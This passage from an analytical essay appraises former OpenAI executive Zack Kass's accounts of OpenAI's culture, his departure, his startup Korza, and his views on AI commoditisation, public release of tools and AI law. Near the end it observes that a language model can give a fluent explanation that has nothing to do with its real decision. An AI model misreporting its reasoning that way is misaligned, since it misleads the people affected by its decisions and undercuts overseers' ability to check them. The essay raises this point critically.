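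The host, Geoff Nielson, had more or less offered Kass this answer. He said he sensed optimism about OpenAI, contrasted it with companies that just want to "make our next buck", and asked if that was fair. Kass agreed, with caveats. He said he wasn't speaking for OpenAI as it operates today, and he knew that the claim "sounds so self-serving". He then seems to have asked himself whether he would admit it if OpenAI had been greedy, and to have answered "Probably not", though the transcript is garbled there. That is unusually frank for a former executive, and it means his word alone can't settle whether OpenAI was greedy.

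A minute earlier, Kass had started to say that Altman would probably like to charge more for AI but couldn't because competition kept pushing the price down. He stopped himself, saying "I shouldn't even say that," and concluded that Altman would probably give it away if he could, although some people would love to capture more of the value.

Kass has little patience with OpenAI's critics. He named Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often writes about the limits of language models, and apparently Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist (the transcript has "John Le Clune"). He says they keep changing their complaint, first that AI was overhyped, then that it was going to destroy the world, then that it was an ecological disaster. He thinks Marcus has built a career on treating OpenAI as the villain because readers like to have one.

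This is unfair to LeCun, who has spent years dismissing the idea that AI will destroy the world. The complaints are also compatible, since a product can be oversold, use a lot of electricity and still be dangerous. Kass has villains too, and in Super Data Science's *Unmetered Intelligence is Heralding the Next Renaissance, with Zack Kass* (2026), he calls the media landscape "a public enemy". He told Jorgenson that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had "done God's work" against social media, partly by giving parents Mark Zuckerberg to hate.

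### What people talked about and what drove decisions

Kass is probably right about OpenAI's culture. Rosenthal, the head of sales, still calls herself an "AGI sherpa", according to Goldman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) If the head of sales talked like that, researchers probably didn't discuss share prices over lunch.

But staff also held shares that kept rising in value, which made it easier not to talk about money. A share sale in 2021 valued the company at about $14 billion, and one under discussion in early 2023 valued it at about $29 billion. By October 2023, just after Kass left, the figure was $86 billion.

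The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The $86 billion share sale would probably have collapsed without him, which gave staff a strong financial reason to sign. They also had other reasons, including loyalty to Altman and anger at how the board had behaved, and it's unclear which mattered most. OpenAI later gave employees an extra month to decide whether to sell their shares.

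The split between commercial and safety-minded staff is a better test, because it was about decisions. It began before Kass arrived. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Helen Toner, a board member until the crisis, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Leike, the head of alignment, resigned that May and wrote that over the past years safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was on the losing side of the argument, so his account is not neutral, but the period he describes overlaps with Kass's time there. Altman's firing is weaker evidence of the split than people often assume, because the board never gave safety as its reason.

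Kass was more reassuring at the time. In an August interview, McIntire School of Commerce's *The Future Is Now* (2023), he said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each had "huge teams" upholding safety standards. That is hard to reconcile with his recollection of how small OpenAI was.

None of this contradicts what Kass says he heard. Toner and Leike complained about oversight and priorities, not about colleagues who wanted to get rich. But both camps could appeal to the mission. Sales were meant to help pay for research and safety work, so someone who wanted to sell faster could sincerely believe they were serving the mission. The company was also planning for very fast growth, which Kass's teams had to help deliver. His memory is decent evidence of how people talked, but we can learn little from it about how OpenAI weighed growth against caution. The 2026 disputes over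 safety at OpenAI don't count against his claim, because they came after he made it and long after the years it describes.

### Why he left

Kass publicly explained his departure in the Fortune op-ed of September 2023. He wrote that he had "stepped out of its innovative epicenter" to influence where AI went, and admitted that this might seem counterintuitive. He argued that the technology was ready but most businesses weren't, citing an Ernst & Young survey in which only half of the chief executives had started adopting AI. He also cited a study in which productivity rose fivefold at businesses that had rebuilt their processes around AI, which is hard to believe as an average. On this view, better models wouldn't help businesses that hadn't changed how they worked, so somebody had to persuade them to change.

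Two years later, on Modern CTO, he gave a slightly different explanation. He said he had noticed a "massive disconnect" between what the AI industry saw coming and what everyone else saw, "from my mom to Jamie Dimon", the head of JPMorgan Chase. He also thought much of the change would come from outside the AI companies. He now emphasized people's lack of understanding more than businesses falling behind, but the two explanations are broadly compatible.

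The August 2023 interview suggests more personal motives. Kass said he had "political aspirations" because the world was about to change so much. He also said he would take a pay cut to play volleyball for two hours a day, and that he was trying to rediscover himself as a friend, a family member and a volleyball player. He didn't give any of these as a reason for leaving OpenAI. Wanting a life outside work would be an ordinary reason to leave a company growing that fast, but the op-ed doesn't include it.

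By then he seems to have stopped running sales. He said he spent most of his time talking to heads of state, regulators and executives, and the McIntire School of Commerce lists his former title at OpenAI as "Futurist". He still spoke of "the companies that we work with", so he may not have left yet. Either way, he probably had little to do with selling ChatGPT Enterprise when it launched at the end of that month.

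There is no sign of a falling-out. Kass told Jorgenson that Altman sent him a supportive note about the book. Al-Sibai takes a less charitable view of Kass's departure in *Former OpenAI Exec Predicts AI Could Be Last Thing Humans Ever Invent*, calling him "something of a self-appointed PR agent". Kass has promoted AI ever since, but he could have done that from inside OpenAI too, probably with a bigger platform.

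### Advising, teaching and Korza

Kass went straight into consulting and public speaking. Hello Partner's *Zack Kass, former OpenAI, talks AI futures, the wounds of social media* (2024) describes a keynote in which he told the audience that GPT-4 was nothing compared with what was in the lab. He had left OpenAI a year earlier, so he was relying on memory or on what former colleagues told him.

He also researches the future of work with the University of Virginia, which has listed him as an adjunct professor, and with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He says his book sold 37,000 copies in its first month.

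In 2026 Kass went back to running a company. He told Modern CTO that he had founded Korza with Roy Singh, formerly chief AI officer at the consulting firm Bain, after the two had worked on Bain's partnership with OpenAI. The partnership dates from February 2023 and is one of the few deals from his OpenAI years that Kass mentions by name. Its first client was Coca-Cola, which Kass now lists among his own clients and may have come to know through the partnership.

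Korza builds technology for mid-sized businesses, many of them family-owned, and Kass calls it "Palantir for the mid-market". He thinks such companies spend too much on software subscriptions and on training people to use them, and that they may also be training a future competitor. His example is law firms that pay Harvey, a legal AI company that could one day open its own law firm. He says his job at Korza is to protect competition and help businesses that have lasted a hundred years last another hundred.

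### Three epiphanies, only one of them named

Kass told Modern CTO that he had three epiphanies at OpenAI, but he named only one, about the application layer. A search of his other talks and interviews doesn't turn up the other two.

Kass draws a lesson about the power of small teams directly from OpenAI's history. Another may be one he stated in August 2023, that "if you build it, they will come" isn't always true, because people have to change their minds about a technology before they use it. He has since developed this into a theory of an "adoption gap" between what a machine can do (the technological threshold) and what people will let it do (the societal threshold).

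His favorite illustration is the elevator. In the 1850s, he says, Elijah Otis built a safe one, but building owners phoned to complain that nobody would ride in it. Otis added mirrors, music and an operator, and people gradually accepted it. The point is a good one, but the inventor's name was Elisha, and the telephone wasn't invented until about twenty years later.

His advice on the application layer has shifted too. In 2026 he told Modern CTO that companies were too fixated on AI apps and should be building AI "as plumbing", because great technology tends to become invisible. Aurora Live's *OpenAI’s Zack Kass* (2026) lists the same idea first among its takeaways from a session with him that summer. ChatGPT's chat window is highly visible, so he seems to think that what worked for ChatGPT won't matter most from now on.

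### Small teams against large companies

Kass draws this lesson from OpenAI, using headcounts that are probably about half the true ones. He told Info-Tech Research Group that AI lets a big company do the same work with fewer people, but also lets anyone who wants to compete with it do so. A life sciences executive had told him that the new competitor was "the expert hobbyist in the garage".

He finds this believable because it happened with computers. In the 1950s a computer filled a room and cost millions of dollars, and nobody would have expected the next great technology companies to start in garages. He thinks the same could happen in medicine, and he calls Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee "totally reasonable", apart from the exact timing.

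OpenAI had a small staff, but its work took far more money than any hobbyist could have spent. According to internal documents that Kahn saw, it spent about $416 million on computing and data in 2022, and $89 million on staff. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly agreed to put in another $10 billion in January 2023.

However, a hobbyist can cheaply rent a finished model and build on it, which is mostly what Kass has in mind, and his lesson is stronger in that case. But he also says that brand, trust and distribution will protect a company when size and clever staff no longer do, and big companies usually have more of all three.

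### Research as a commodity

Many executives wanted to work with OpenAI because it was the best. Kass says it took work to convince them that OpenAI made "incredible products" but that its research was a commodity others could supply just as well. Speaking to Nielson, he pointed to DeepSeek as evidence. The Chinese company released a model in January 2025 that rivaled OpenAI's best at a much lower price.

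He goes further and treats DeepSeek as the best evidence that no company will dominate AI. Once several labs can make similar models, they have to compete on price. If some of them let people download their models, users can eventually run AI on their own devices without paying for each use. "You won't be able to tax a service that is effectively free," he says. In March 2026 he told Super Data Science that he could run Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, on his Mac Studio, a desktop computer that costs thousands of dollars when fitted with enough memory for a model that size.

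DeepSeek's model came out more than a year after Kass left OpenAI, so the evidence for this lesson postdates his time there, even if he had the idea earlier. The lesson fits with what he learned from ChatGPT. If rivals can match a company's model, the company has to compete on the product around it.

The best objection is that models don't become interchangeable just because competitors catch up. Many customers care a great deal about having the best model now, not an equally good one some months later. Most of the growth in OpenAI's revenue has come since DeepSeek's release, which would be odd if its service were effectively free. Kass could reply that people are paying for the product. That is a fair answer for ChatGPT, but it works less well for the API, which has no application layer.

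His own business is also in tension with the lesson. In October 2025, while describing the company that seems to have become Korza, he said, "There's a concentration of resources happening right now," and that he wanted to help everyone else catch up. He may mean that a family business can have access to cheap models and still lack people who know how to use them. That is plausible, but if so, falling prices won't be enough to stop a few companies from dominating.

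### Releasing powerful tools to everyone

Kass reached this argument after he left OpenAI, though he connects it with what he calls "the ChatGPT effect", in which teenagers discover new technology before world leaders do. In 2025 journalists called him about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and asked how the company could flood the internet with "slop". He told Modern CTO that he saw only two alternatives to releasing it publicly: either nobody builds such a tool, which he doesn't believe in, or a company builds it in secret and perhaps shares it with "a few Hollywood studios" or the highest bidder. He would rather everyone see where the technology is going.

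He is talking about public access. OpenAI let people use Sora but, unlike DeepSeek, didn't let them download the model and run it themselves.

His two alternatives leave out gradual release, which OpenAI had used for the GPT-3 API and ChatGPT. A company can also show the public what a system does before letting everyone use it. Sora is a less convenient example now that OpenAI has cut it. Altman and Brockman discuss why in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026).

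This is also in tension with his views on crime. In the same interview he called for very harsh punishment of people who steal with deepfakes, and a video generator open to everyone makes deepfakes easier to produce. He can hold both views if he thinks punishing misuse is better than restricting tools, but that approach depends heavily on catching offenders.

### What the law should cover

Kass said in October 2025 that he had become interested in this subject over the previous three years, or since about the time ChatGPT launched. He was struck by how many experts in "responsible AI" had appeared overnight, and wanted to know what "the grift" was, a word he says he uses partly as a joke. He concluded that most existing laws still work when a company uses AI, and that lawmakers should avoid anything performative. He thinks new laws should deal with alignment, explainability and bad actors,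 and "not much else".

Kass uses "alignment" to mean that a model should care about human values and the consequences of its actions. He told McKinsey that this isn't technically hard: "We've actually proven that we're pretty good at alignment." Many alignment researchers would dispute that, probably including Leike. Kass thinks the real difficulty is that people disagree about values, so a model aligned with one religion or country may be misaligned with another. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because a law that requires alignment has to specify whose values count, and he doesn't say how it should.

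Kass cares most about explainability when machines make decisions about people, as in loan approvals or small claims courts. He accepts that machines will make mistakes but wants them to give their reasons, which he thinks people often can't or won't do. For example, no judge would admit to adding six months to a sentence because of a bad night's sleep. But a language model can also give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with its decision, so a law requiring explanations would need a way to check them. Joel Beasley, the host of Modern CTO, suggested something easier to enforce, which was to make companies publish the hidden instructions they give their chatbots, like the ingredients on a food label. Kass called that explainability as well, although people couldn't learn from those instructions why a bank's model had turned them down.

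Kass worries most about bad actors, and fears "the psycho in the garage" more than hostile governments. He told McKinsey, without giving a source, that roughly 9% of people are ill-intentioned or antisocial, and that AI lets them do far more damage. He argues that American fraud law is out of date because the penalty depends on how much prosecutors can prove someone tried to steal, which made sense when fraud took an elaborate con. Phishing costs almost nothing, so he wants courts to assume that anyone caught phishing was targeting many people, much as they infer an intent to sell drugs.

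The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the quantity of drugs is evidence of dealing, while one fraudulent email doesn't prove that the sender wrote a thousand more. Kass also says he helped with a recent Florida law that allows people who use technology to steal from the elderly to be extradited to the state and imprisoned for up to 25 years. He hopes the penalty will scare criminals into choosing some other crime. It may deter those in the United States, but many online scammers work from countries that won't extradite them.
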